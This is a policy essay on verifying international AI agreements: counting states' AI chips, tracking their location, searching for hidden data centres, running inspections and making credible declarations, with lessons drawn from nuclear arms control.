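Domestic production is harder for outsiders to count because the manufacturer, buyer and regulator are all in the same country. Epoch AI's smuggling report implies that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories by the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts legal purchases from foreign companies at just over 460,000. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives a rough estimate of 740,000 made in China, though the two figures come from different sources.

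Memory currently limits how many AI chips Huawei, the main Chinese manufacturer, can make. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, falling to 11 times by 2028 as Chinese memory production grows. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply that year, it would produce only about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. Inspectors could now learn a lot about Huawei's output from foreign memory suppliers, but they will need access to Chinese memory factories once those factories make most of the supply.

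The choice of unit also affects the total. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with American export rules, and Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million of them before April 2025. Those chips amount to only about 224,000 H100-equivalents, because the H20 is slow at arithmetic. But it has plenty of fast memory, and ChinaTalk argues that it runs trained models better than the H100. An inventory should therefore list the number of each chip model, so that governments can recalculate the total if the agreement changes from limiting training to limiting use.

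A country's chip count depends on whether it includes chips waiting to cross its border. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter mainland China. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, but Chinese customs had not yet let these chips in. A treaty that did not specify whether to count such chips could create a gap six times as large as the one in the worked example, even if nobody lied.

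Companies can also rent chips in another country. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be using between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents through cloud providers. The range is wide because providers do not publish the figure. Even a perfect balance for China would miss these chips, since they never enter the country.

The simplest rule would be for each state to declare every chip on its territory, whoever owns or rents it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most developers of leading models do not own the chips they use, so a list of owners would not show who was training what. Under the territorial rule, the host country would declare rented chips, but only if it had joined the agreement.

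Starting late makes it harder to count a country's chips. Companies have sold about 20 million H100-equivalents since 2022, and nobody kept a common register of where they went. The operators of South Africa's enrichment plant kept daily logs for that one site, but anyone compiling a chip inventory would have to reconstruct years of sales by thousands of companies, some of which have closed or have something to hide.

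### Proposals for keeping track

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) set out the plan that many later proposals build on. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and developers would keep enough records to show how they had produced it. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and check the snapshots against the records. The plan works only if inspectors know where the chips are, so Shavit also wanted them to monitor the supply chain and stop anyone from building up a large untracked stock. Several technical steps were still unsolved research problems.

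Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, concentrate on finding the chips. A state would report its stock, inspectors would visit and count it, and cameras would then monitor the building for any removals. For new chips, tracking would begin at the factory. They think tracking chips is more reliable than looking for secret data centres, partly because the supply chain is narrow and partly because developers may learn to train one model across many small sites. If they do, 100,000 missing chips could be spread across twenty sites of 5,000 each.

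Visits and cameras need no new technology, but governments would have to let foreigners into some of their most sensitive buildings. Scher and Thiergart accept that most of their other mechanisms need years of development, and that the whole approach fails if smugglers can remove chips from the supply chain before anyone registers them.

Baker and colleagues treat hidden chips as a separate problem from checking what declared chips do. They propose six layers of evidence, from security features in the chips to interviews, whistleblowers and spying. The layers that rely on people could start fairly soon, but nobody knows how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a hidden stock and how loyal they are to the state. A state could probably get around the technical layers until engineers improve them significantly.

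IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes a central register together with software that checks where each chip is. The check measures how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so an answer that takes 10 milliseconds must come from within 1,000 km:

maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × response time ÷ 2

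Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore, so a signal through fibre would take at least 38 milliseconds to travel from a Singapore server to a chip in Shanghai and back. The chip's owner could delay the reply to make the chip look further away, but could not make it look nearer.

The chip proves its identity with a secret key. If somebody extracted the key from a chip in Shanghai and put it in a device in Singapore, the chip would appear to be in Singapore. A chip that does not respond is also a problem, because it may be broken, switched off or in another country. If 2 percent of 5 million registered chips did not respond, inspectors would again have 100,000 to look for, although this time they would have a list of them.

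CSET's researchers compared five kinds of location check, including video inspections and inventory software, and found that only physical inspections and response-time checks were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than response-time checks. The researchers still recommend inspections for following up leads, and Tavenner reports that they see serious limitations in response-time checks.

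The main limitation of using location checks to support a claim of completeness is that they cover only registered chips. They could show that a registered chip had moved from Malaysia to China, but they would not reveal a chip that Huawei had made and never registered, or an older chip without the software.

### The law at the end of 2026

As of early December 2026, American law did not require AI chips to report their location. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported chips to have a way to detect illegal diversion. Congress was then negotiating whether to include it in the annual defence bill.

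The chip industry has questioned whether this is possible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, and Foster says it put nothing in writing. His account is believable because response-time checks are fairly simple.

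The bill may still produce weak checks. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would let the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including "periodic" audits, and take up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman, who is not a lawyer, objects that an owner who knew when the auditors were coming could move things before they arrived. The copied serial numbers suggest this is a real danger.

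A separate rule on rented chips took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres using advanced American chips need a licence to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Many American-owned buyers are exempt from this second requirement, but their suppliers must report the sales.

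The licences and reports will give American officials better records of where new chips go, though the agency that enforces the rules has very few staff. An international inspectorate could use those records only if the American government shared them. The records will also contain little information about chips sold before the rule. Similarly, the Chip Security Act's requirement applies when somebody exports or transfers a chip, so chips already installed abroad would apparently be exempt until they changed hands.

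## Searching for undeclared data centres

The 100,000 missing H100s in the earlier example would draw about 130 MW if switched on. Epoch AI estimates that a small city such as Albany, New York, needs less than half that. Nearly all of the electricity would turn into heat that the building would have to remove. Inspectors who could not trace the chips through sales records could therefore look for the building instead, and errors in the records would not affect that search.

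### Signs of a large data centre

The sizes in this table come mostly from *How to Catch a GPU* and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. The sizes are for sites that nobody is trying to hide.

| Sign | Becomes distinctive at | What looks similar | Earliest warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building work | 50–100 MW | Warehouses, factories | A year or more before start-up |
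| Power supply | About 10 MW | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, cold stores | When somebody asks for a connection |
| Cooling equipment | About 10 MW | Hospitals, hotels and offices, below that size | Late in construction |
| Waste heat | Not established | Other industry that runs hot | After start-up |
| Orders from suppliers | Not established | Ordinary data centres | Before or during construction |
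| Staff movements | Depends on how many people work there | Commercial secrecy | During hiring |
| Whistleblowers and intelligence | Any size, but fewer people know about a small site | False or forged tips | Unpredictable |

Construction usually gives searchers the most time to spot a data centre. The Federation of American Scientists says one normally takes 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. It used satellite images to follow a 100 MW project at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. Two fenced construction yards were visible in May 2024, five months before the developer, Khazna, announced the data centre. Khazna said in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was still going up in August. The company may have meant something else by "steel structures".

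The analyst already knew where the Ajman site was. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that ordinary satellite images are much use for finding data centres from scratch, because the buildings may look too generic. Once a site is finished, little changes outside except the cars. Searching a whole country would also be expensive. Commercial images start at about $15 per square kilometre, so covering China's 9.6 million km² once would cost at least $144 million. Governments with their own satellites don't have to buy images, but they would still have to examine them.

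The building may also be years older than the AI chips inside it. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) notes that Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio began as a conventional data centre in 2017 and switched to AI in early 2025. Inspectors would have to keep watching ordinary data centres for new power and cooling equipment.

A 130 MW data centre needs a substation and heavy power lines. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, points out that public satellite images already show the lines that feed aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which need comparable amounts of power. If the electricity company cooperates, inspectors can also look for demand that stays high day and night, since most commercial buildings use much less power at night.

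Cryptocurrency mines have the same flat demand. American officials have identified 137 of them with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW, averaging 75 MW each, so a search based on power use would turn up many innocent sites of roughly the right size. Requests for new grid connections would give an earlier warning but more false leads. GlobeSt reports that developers of "phantom data centers" have asked for power without firm plans to build.

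There is less evidence that inspectors could find data centres by their waste heat. Scher's draft treaty says that AI data centres generally have distinctive thermal signatures, and Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to tell whether a known site is running. But the Federation of American Scientists lists thermal images from satellites only as a subject for future research. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched on 30 March 2026, can pick out details 3.5 metres across, which would probably be enough to see warm roofs and cooling units. Inspectors would still see the heat only after the chips had started running.

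### What Epoch AI's map has found

Epoch AI's map of AI data centres is the best public test of satellite tracking. It began in November 2025 with 13 of the largest American sites (Epoch AI, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*). 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes an estimate that the map then covered 15 percent of the world's AI computing power. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and 44 percent of the world total (Epoch AI, *AI data centers*). The estimate for 3 December is 46 percent, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent (Epoch AI, *Methodology*).

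That 46 percent is not a detection probability. Epoch AI concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, so it has not looked for much of the rest. But it usually learns of a data centre from company announcements, news reports or social media, and then confirms the details with images and building permits. Inspectors could not expect that help with a secret site.

A rough location can be enough to find a data centre in satellite images. When a newspaper reported that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched images of the county, found freshly cleared land, and matched the buildings to those at an Amazon site in Indiana. At Natanz, too, a tip came before the satellite images. Epoch AI's researchers also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites they had not known about while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre.

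To tell a data centre from a warehouse, the researchers look for cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation. They then use the cooling units to estimate the power of the computers:

computing power = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. One Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, for a calculated total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building implies about 212 MW. At roughly 30 MW per tower, the 100,000 missing chips would need about five towers.

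Most estimates are less exact. Epoch AI expects its figure for a site's computing power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. For an estimate of 130 MW, that range is 93 to 182 MW, or about 71,000 to 140,000 H100s. The errors are larger when analysts misidentify the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size.

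Some data centre designs are hard to spot. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space. In China, substations often sit inside plain rectangular buildings, although the cables coming out are still visible. Epoch AI says it misses many sites below 100 MW, which together could hold a lot of computing power.

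### The limit at about 10 MW

*How to Catch a GPU* puts the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s. This figure rests on one experiment, in which Joshua Clymer built a program to classify buildings in satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The test included none between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true limit could be well under 10 MW. But the experiment doesn't show how well the program would find data centres that a state was hiding, and Amazon's fanless buildings suggest that some sites above 10 MW could also escape notice.

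Cooling needs are a physical reason to expect a limit of about this size. A data centre with 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 m² but needs large cooling towers or chillers. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 m² have a cooling tower, but only 3 percent of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside a small building looks unusual. A data centre with 1,000 chips needs the kind of cooling equipment found on hospitals and supermarkets. A hundred chips fit into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

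Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures, but they also see only the outside of the building, and a state can refuse to let them fly over.

Inspectors could visit every candidate site if there were few enough. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, probably an undercount, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Ten teams that each visited one site every working day would need about six months to cover 1,325 sites and about 12 years to cover 30,000.

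Scher's draft treaty would require monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s and their servers draw about 21 kW, nearly 500 times less than the 10 MW limit. No one could use satellites to show that a state had no undeclared clusters of that size.

*How to Catch a GPU* gives no percentage for sites that a government is concealing. It judges that a hidden site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to maintain, but that inspectors could not rule out sites of between 10,000 and 100,000.

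### Suppliers, staff and informants

To build a hidden data centre, a state has to buy chips, chillers, generators and transformers. Chips are the most specialised of these, and sales records can often identify who bought them, but not which building they are in. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. It estimates that more work would leave about a million unaccounted for, which gives a rough ceiling on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Other equipment is weaker evidence because ordinary data centres buy it too, but a delivery of large chillers to an address with no declared data centre would still be worth asking about.

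Staff movements are harder to interpret. Cars outside a building show that people work there but not what they do. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals, only two of which would monitor where AI researchers are employed. Researchers who suddenly stop publishing may have joined a secret state project or a company that does not publish its research.

Whistleblowers could reveal a site of any size, and Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well. Suppose 500 people know about a site and each has a 0.1 percent chance per year of telling inspectors. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one tells is 39 percent in a year and 71 percent over a construction period of two and a half years. With 50 people, the chance is 5 percent in a year and 12 percent over two and a half. The 0.1 percent is an assumption, and the decisions would not be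 independent if these people feared the same police force.

Interviews can help when no whistleblower comes forward. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could compare employees' answers for inconsistencies. They treat satellite images and public information as supplements to whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. But intelligence agencies can be slow to share what they know, as they were with Fordow.

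### Data centres under the sea

A few companies have put servers in sealed capsules on the seabed, where the water cools them. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, asked whether a state could use such a site to train a leading model with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. They concluded that it was possible in principle, but only for a wealthy state that cared more about secrecy than about cost or speed. Power and cooling would be manageable, but repair is the main obstacle because large training runs need constant hands-on maintenance.

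A finished underwater data centre would be hard to detect. Satellites would probably not detect its heat except in shallow, calm water. Underwater microphones would work slightly better, but other coastal equipment makes similar sounds. Inspectors would have their best chance during construction and maintenance, when they could watch the few shipyards able to build the capsules and the ships able to lay the power cables. Teague and colleagues consider an underwater site less likely than a hidden one on land, but they still recommend that intelligence agencies follow the technology.

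### Training one model at many sites

Developers normally keep the chips for a training run close together because the chips must exchange so much data. Each group of chips works through different examples and calculates corrections to the model. After every step, the groups combine their corrections so that they all continue with the same model.

Suppose a model has a trillion adjustable values and each site has to send two bytes for every value at each training step. Sending those 2 terabytes takes 160 seconds over a connection of 100 gigabits per second. If the calculation takes 10 seconds a step, the chips would spend most of their time waiting. Newer methods let each site train its own copy for many steps before exchanging the accumulated changes. One exchange every 100 steps would cut the average delay to 1.6 seconds a step. The copies drift apart between exchanges, which can make the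 final model somewhat worse.

Clark (2025) reported in *Import AI 398* that Google DeepMind had found a way to train across separate sites with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, pointed out that a lot of AI policy assumes governments can control AI by monitoring large data centres, and that this kind of training undermines the assumption. DeepMind tested the method on models much smaller than the leading ones, so the result did not prove that a state could train a leading model this way. However, the result is almost two years old, and inspectors should allow for the possibility that someone may have improved on the method since.

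If the 100,000 missing chips were split among twenty sites, each site would draw only about 6.5 MW. Inspectors would then be looking for smaller buildings, all below the 10 MW limit, instead of one very conspicuous cluster.

Twenty sites also give inspectors twenty chances to find one. If each site independently had a 5 percent chance of being discovered, inspectors would have a 64 percent chance of finding at least one. The real figure is probably lower, because the chances would not be independent for sites with the same design and security. One discovery could lead to others through shared suppliers, staff or data connections.

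Scher and Thiergart expect that a ban on large training runs would push violators towards many smaller sites, and conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres. For declared data centres, they suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast internal links but only a slow link to the outside, which could send text answers to users but would be too slow for a larger training run. Inspectors would need access to the building to check this, so the measure would not help with sites they have not found.

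Better training methods may also reduce the amount of computing power that matters. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. One reader objected that researchers might meanwhile discover a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make restrictions on giant data centres useless. Another replied that about 90 percent of progress in algorithms depends on large-scale computing, but gave no source for the figure. If the first reader is right, satellite searches for giant data centres would miss the sites that matter.

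### From suspicion to finding

A local dispute in Memphis, Tennessee, shows how outside observation can lead to a correction. The AI company xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data centre, but in spring 2025 a hired plane photographed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and in July it received approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October shows 12. This took about half a year in a country where people could fly over the site and complain to the authorities.

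Under an AI agreement, inspectors would first ask the state what the building is for. The owner of a cryptocurrency mine could answer with electricity bills, equipment invoices and photographs of the machines. Inspectors should ask how much power the site uses before they reveal their own estimate, as the IAEA team in South Africa did when it asked about the Potchefstroom explosion without mentioning the laboratory's result.

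If the answer did not settle the matter, inspectors would ask to go inside. They could then see whether the racks held AI chips and compare the chips' identities with the declared inventory. They would need to arrive quickly. At Lashkar Ab'ad in Iran, inspectors arrived three months after the laser equipment had gone. AI chips leave no radioactive particles behind, but the cooling equipment and substation are much harder to move than the servers, so the state would need a good explanation for a hall with cooling for 130 MW and no computers. The electricity company's records would also show when the building had been running at full power.

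Existing proposals differ on who could demand such a visit. Six of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* include challenge inspections, an arms control term for visits to places that inspectors or other governments find suspicious. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) treat inspections as requiring the suspected state's permission. Scher's draft treaty would let either domestic authorities or the international verification body inspect a building with unusually high power use.

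Domestic inspectors would be useful against a company hiding chips from its own government, but they would reassure nobody if the government itself owned the chips. Somebody outside the country therefore needs the right to demand access. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives this right to every member state, and lets a three-quarters majority of the treaty's executive council block a request. This makes it hard for one government to protect an ally, but it also lets a hostile government request visits to sensitive sites merely to see what is there. An international body could screen the requests, though it would then need its own analysts and access to other countries' intelligence.

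If inspectors found undeclared chips, *How to Catch a GPU* would have the state either place them under monitoring or dismantle them. If they found declared chips but could not establish what the chips were doing, Scher's draft treaty would require the state to switch them off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off. A state might also refuse the visit, as North Korea did in 1993. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could make refusal itself a violation, so that inspectors would not have to prove what was in the building.

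## Making a credible claim that no AI compute is undeclared

A government with no hidden data centres does not have to wait for inspectors to demand a visit. It can make the claim itself and let others test it. "We have no undeclared compute" is too vague to test, because nobody has agreed on what belongs on the list. A testable version might read:

> On 1 January 2027, the attached register listed every cluster of AI chips above 16 H100-equivalents on our territory, whoever owned it. It also listed every such cluster abroad that our government or companies owned or rented. We have searched for others and believe any we missed total less than 10,000 H100-equivalents.

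The threshold of 16 comes from the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would exceed the threshold by accident. These chips would need about two years to carry out 10²⁴ operations, and the draft would ban training runs larger than that. The draft also sets a limit on memory, which would cover groups of memory-rich chips like the H20.

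The 10,000 in the last sentence is roughly the size of the smallest data centre that satellites can reliably find. That figure would suit an agreement covering only the largest training runs, but it is far too loose for Scher's draft. Under the draft's assumptions, 10,000 H100s could complete a banned run in about 28 hours.

The register can describe only one day, but inspectors will need years of earlier records to check it. The state should also say in advance how it counts chips in transit, in customs warehouses or in storage. Under a treaty with many members, the country hosting rented chips could declare them. A state making the claim alone can't rely on host countries to do this, so it should list the chips its government and companies rent abroad.

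The claim has to cover military and intelligence chips. A government planning a secret AI project would probably run it on those chips, so a claim that left them out would reassure nobody. The state can let inspectors count the chips while keeping the work done on them confidential.

Private companies may hide chips from their own government. South Africa's foreign ministry did not know about the depleted uranium at Somchem, and a government could make the same honest mistake about a data centre. The government should therefore explain how it searched, who had to report chips and what happened to those who did not.

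### From keeping records to renewing the claim

Before announcing anything, the government should tell ministries, companies and suppliers to keep every record of buying, moving, powering and scrapping AI chips. It can publish a digital fingerprint of the records now and show the records later, although this would not prove that the records were accurate to begin with. Outsiders should be suspicious if the records start after the largest purchases, or if officials destroyed any shortly before the announcement.

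The state then declares its chips. Scher's draft treaty gives the state 120 days to register each cluster's location, chip types, quantities, serial numbers and network connections. The state must then update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. According to the draft, registration could start with the largest sites, but this could give a state more chances to hide the rest.

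Other governments should finish their own lists of sites before they see the register, and the state would need a very good explanation for any listed site that is missing from it. If those governments know of 40 sites, and the state has left out one site in 20 at random, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one of the 40 is missing. A cheating state would leave out the sites it thought nobody knew about, so a perfect match is weaker evidence than the 87 percent figure suggests.

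Next, the state has to reconcile the register with sales and customs records, where a 2 percent error could hide 100,000 chips. The draft counts broken chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction. Outsiders should worry if the state says that all the missing chips were scrapped. Foreign evidence is especially useful here because the state doesn't write it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes a precedent in Iran's nuclear deal, which required UN Security Council approval for many of Iran's nuclear-related imports. A similar channel for AI chips would give inspectors an independent list of imports.

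When the state opens its sites, inspectors can pick serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. As with the vets' cattle, a random sample of about 300 would probably reveal a large site where 1 percent of the chips were missing. Baker also suggests counting the chips in server rooms, checking rooms that supposedly have none, and watching the exits during the visit. Operators would have to keep new chips on site for a minimum period. Otherwise, they could always say that a requested chip had left the day before. Visiting several sites on the same day would make it harder to show the same chips twice. Delays, locked rooms and duplicate serial numbers would be grounds for doubt.

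The number of visits seems manageable. The IAEA carried out about 2,900 field inspections in 2019, and Baker cites estimates of 100 to 1,000 large data centres worldwide. Baker roughly calculates that the direct cost of inspecting them would be less than ten times the cost of nuclear inspections, and might be lower than the nuclear cost.

Some findings will not fit the register, such as a large substation beside a building that supposedly has no computers. The state should explain them with documents by an agreed deadline. It should also say directly whether anyone in the country has a cluster that is not on the register, and whether any part of the government has ordered one, at home or abroad. South African officials gave inspectors a scripted line about the Vela flash that did not answer the obvious question. A state damages its credibility more by changing its story whenever new evidence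 appears, as Iraq and Iran did, than by admitting a gap.

Finally, the state has to renew the claim, because it could buy more chips the day after the inspectors leave. Outsiders should stop relying on the claim if the state updates the register but cancels the visits.

### What carries over from nuclear arms control

Mauricio Baker, who later led the study that proposed six layers of verification, compared three kinds of nuclear agreement: treaties against the spread of weapons, limits on American and Soviet (later Russian) arsenals, and test bans. Baker found that the strongest widely used verification system for each kind had no known major failure. Weaker earlier systems did fail, including the IAEA's in Iraq.

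Baker draws "qualified optimism" from this record. States objected to nuclear inspections because of secrecy, cost and the lack of legal precedent, and Baker argues that these problems need not be worse for AI. In preparation, engineers would have to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and governments would have to set up a limited inspection system that they could strengthen later, just as the IAEA started with research reactors.

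The record offers limited reassurance because, as Baker acknowledges, the public would not know about a well-kept secret. Detection could also be slow. Russia began developing a missile banned by a 1987 treaty about five years before the United States accused it of a violation, though Baker thinks Russia had gained little from the missile by then.

A five-year delay would matter more for AI. Scher's draft treaty cites an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a project that once took 100,000 chips would need only 10,000 after about two years, which is the fewest that satellites can reliably detect. After five years it would need about 400.

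*How to Catch a GPU* concludes that finding hidden capacity is the first check to fail as the computing power needed shrinks. Tracking new chips and monitoring known ones should work for longer, because inspectors follow each chip and do not have to recognise a large building. The draft treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms. Its drafters think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills. But inspectors would have to establish what those people were working on, which seems harder than counting chips.

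According to Baker, AI chips also leave behind no obvious equivalent of uranium particles. Inspectors who arrived after a state had emptied a data centre might be able to tell that it had held computers, but not what the computers had been used for.

A large stock of chips is not suspicious in itself, because chips have many lawful uses. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that arms control is harder when inspectors cannot easily tell military from civilian uses and when a technology is used across much of the economy. An article in War on the Rocks points out that a training cluster is a physical installation that inspectors could monitor, but that the same cluster may serve researchers, customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces.

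A complete list of sites would therefore leave open what the declared chips were doing. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting. The data centre logs what its chips do, inspectors check the logs, and everyone looks at how much chip time remains unexplained. Suppose a site has 100,000 H100s and the checked logs cover 98 percent of a 30-day month:

100,000 chips × 720 hours × 0.02 = 1.44 million chip-hours

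At the speed the draft treaty assumes, that is enough for about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times the treaty's limit. The logs would have to cover about 99.6 percent of the month to rule out a single banned run.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) objects more broadly that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can check against objective standards, while nobody has a comparable way to detect harm from an AI system before it happens. This is a good reason to doubt a promise that a model is safe, but a weaker objection to a claim about chips, which inspectors can count. Chips also have one advantage over uranium, because far fewer companies and countries can make the most advanced ones.

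### A full declaration is also a target list

An enemy could use a register of every data centre to choose targets. Coe and Vaynman argue that this kind of danger is the main obstacle to arms control. A state has reason to refuse thorough inspections if they would give a rival a military advantage, but the rival may learn too little from safer inspections to trust that the state is complying. In some cases no level of inspection satisfies both sides, and they fail to reach an agreement that both would otherwise prefer.

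AI could easily be one of those cases. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that a state would probably sabotage a rival's AI project if the rival seemed close to dominating all others. It might start with spying and cyberattacks, and could go as far as bombing data centres. They call the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" and think it could deter a reckless race. But a government that believed this argument would have a reason to hide some of its compute even if it intended to keep to an agreement. Since the bombing of 2025, Iran has cited the threat of new attacks in refusing to discuss nuclear monitoring.

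Scher's draft treaty would give a nervous government more reason to worry. It would gather chips into monitored facilities, partly so that other states could disable them more easily if the owner broke the agreement.

Baker replies that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. This is a useful precedent, but both countries had missile submarines that the other could not easily find. Their 1991 treaty, START I, also let either side suspend almost all verification while it dispersed its forces in a crisis. A state cannot disperse a data centre in the same way, and a break in inspections would be an ideal time for it to move chips to a secret site.

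The danger of disclosing the largest data centres may be overstated, since Epoch AI's public map already shows where many of them are. A rival would learn more from a list of smaller or backup sites, or from details of which chips did military work. The risk is also greater for a country that could not retaliate.

A state could reduce the danger by publishing only a digital fingerprint of each entry in the register and revealing the entry itself when inspectors had a reason to see it. If a satellite found an unfamiliar data centre, the state could open the matching entry and prove that it had declared the site beforehand. If it had no such entry, inspectors would know that the site was undeclared. Arms control researchers have proposed a similar system for nuclear warheads. Inspectors would still need to open some entries at random to check that they were correct, and each one would reveal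 a location, but a leak would expose only part of the list. That would help, because news of South Africa's uranium began leaking almost at once despite the IAEA's confidentiality rules.

### Where governments stand in December 2026

No government has submitted its AI chips for international checking, and recent official commitments do not include it. On 4 December the White House said that American AI developers had agreed to set minimum standards for oversight by 31 January 2027. They will also hire an external auditor to verify the safety of their models, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). An audit of models would not show how many chips the country had, and an auditor hired by American companies would probably not reassure China.

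In November ten countries, including the United States, India, Japan and the United Kingdom, signed the San Francisco Declaration. It aims to combat the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). This could lead to better records of where chips go, but China did not sign, and keeping technology from others is a different task from giving them access to one's own sites.

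The United States and China have at least discussed holding talks on AI. Beijing announced a government dialogue on AI as a formal result of the May 2026 summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* noted that Washington had so far issued no parallel statement. According to amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the American government on 28 July to support tools for pacing automated AI development.

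Outside experts disagree about how far such talks could go. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, argues that Beijing will not negotiate on AI safety in good faith, and recommends a narrow dialogue with maximum pressure through export controls. If McGuire is right about Beijing, other governments should be very suspicious of any Chinese declaration. But tighter controls would give China more reason to leave smuggled chips off the register. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, favours a more modest approach, "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would work on safety at home, which would require much less trust.

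Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Chinese and Western researchers, are more hopeful about verification itself. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, they want to turn broad goals for AI into specific claims that others can check. They accept that some methods are more mature than others and that any arrangement acceptable to both countries will need more research and testing.

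### What could start now

Inspections could start soon, and Baker and colleagues say whistleblower programmes could too, but most of the technical methods for checking what chips do still need development. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one device for monitoring existing chips in less than two years. The draft treaty's 2025 estimate for developing chip security that could withstand a capable state was two to five years.

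| Action | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Preserve government records of AI chips and publish their fingerprints | Can start now |
| Declare the largest sites and invite foreign inspectors to count the chips | Can start now, if the owners agree |
| Interview staff and open a channel for whistleblowers | Can start now; protecting them may need a new law |
| Make private owners register every cluster above the threshold | New national law |
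| Let inspectors see suppliers' records and watch the destruction of old chips | New law or an international agreement |
| Let inspectors visit undeclared sites at short notice | International agreement |
| Prove a chip's identity and location even if its owner tries to fake them | New technology |
| Check what chips are doing without exposing secrets | New technology |
| Reliably find small hidden clusters | New technology, with no proven method yet |
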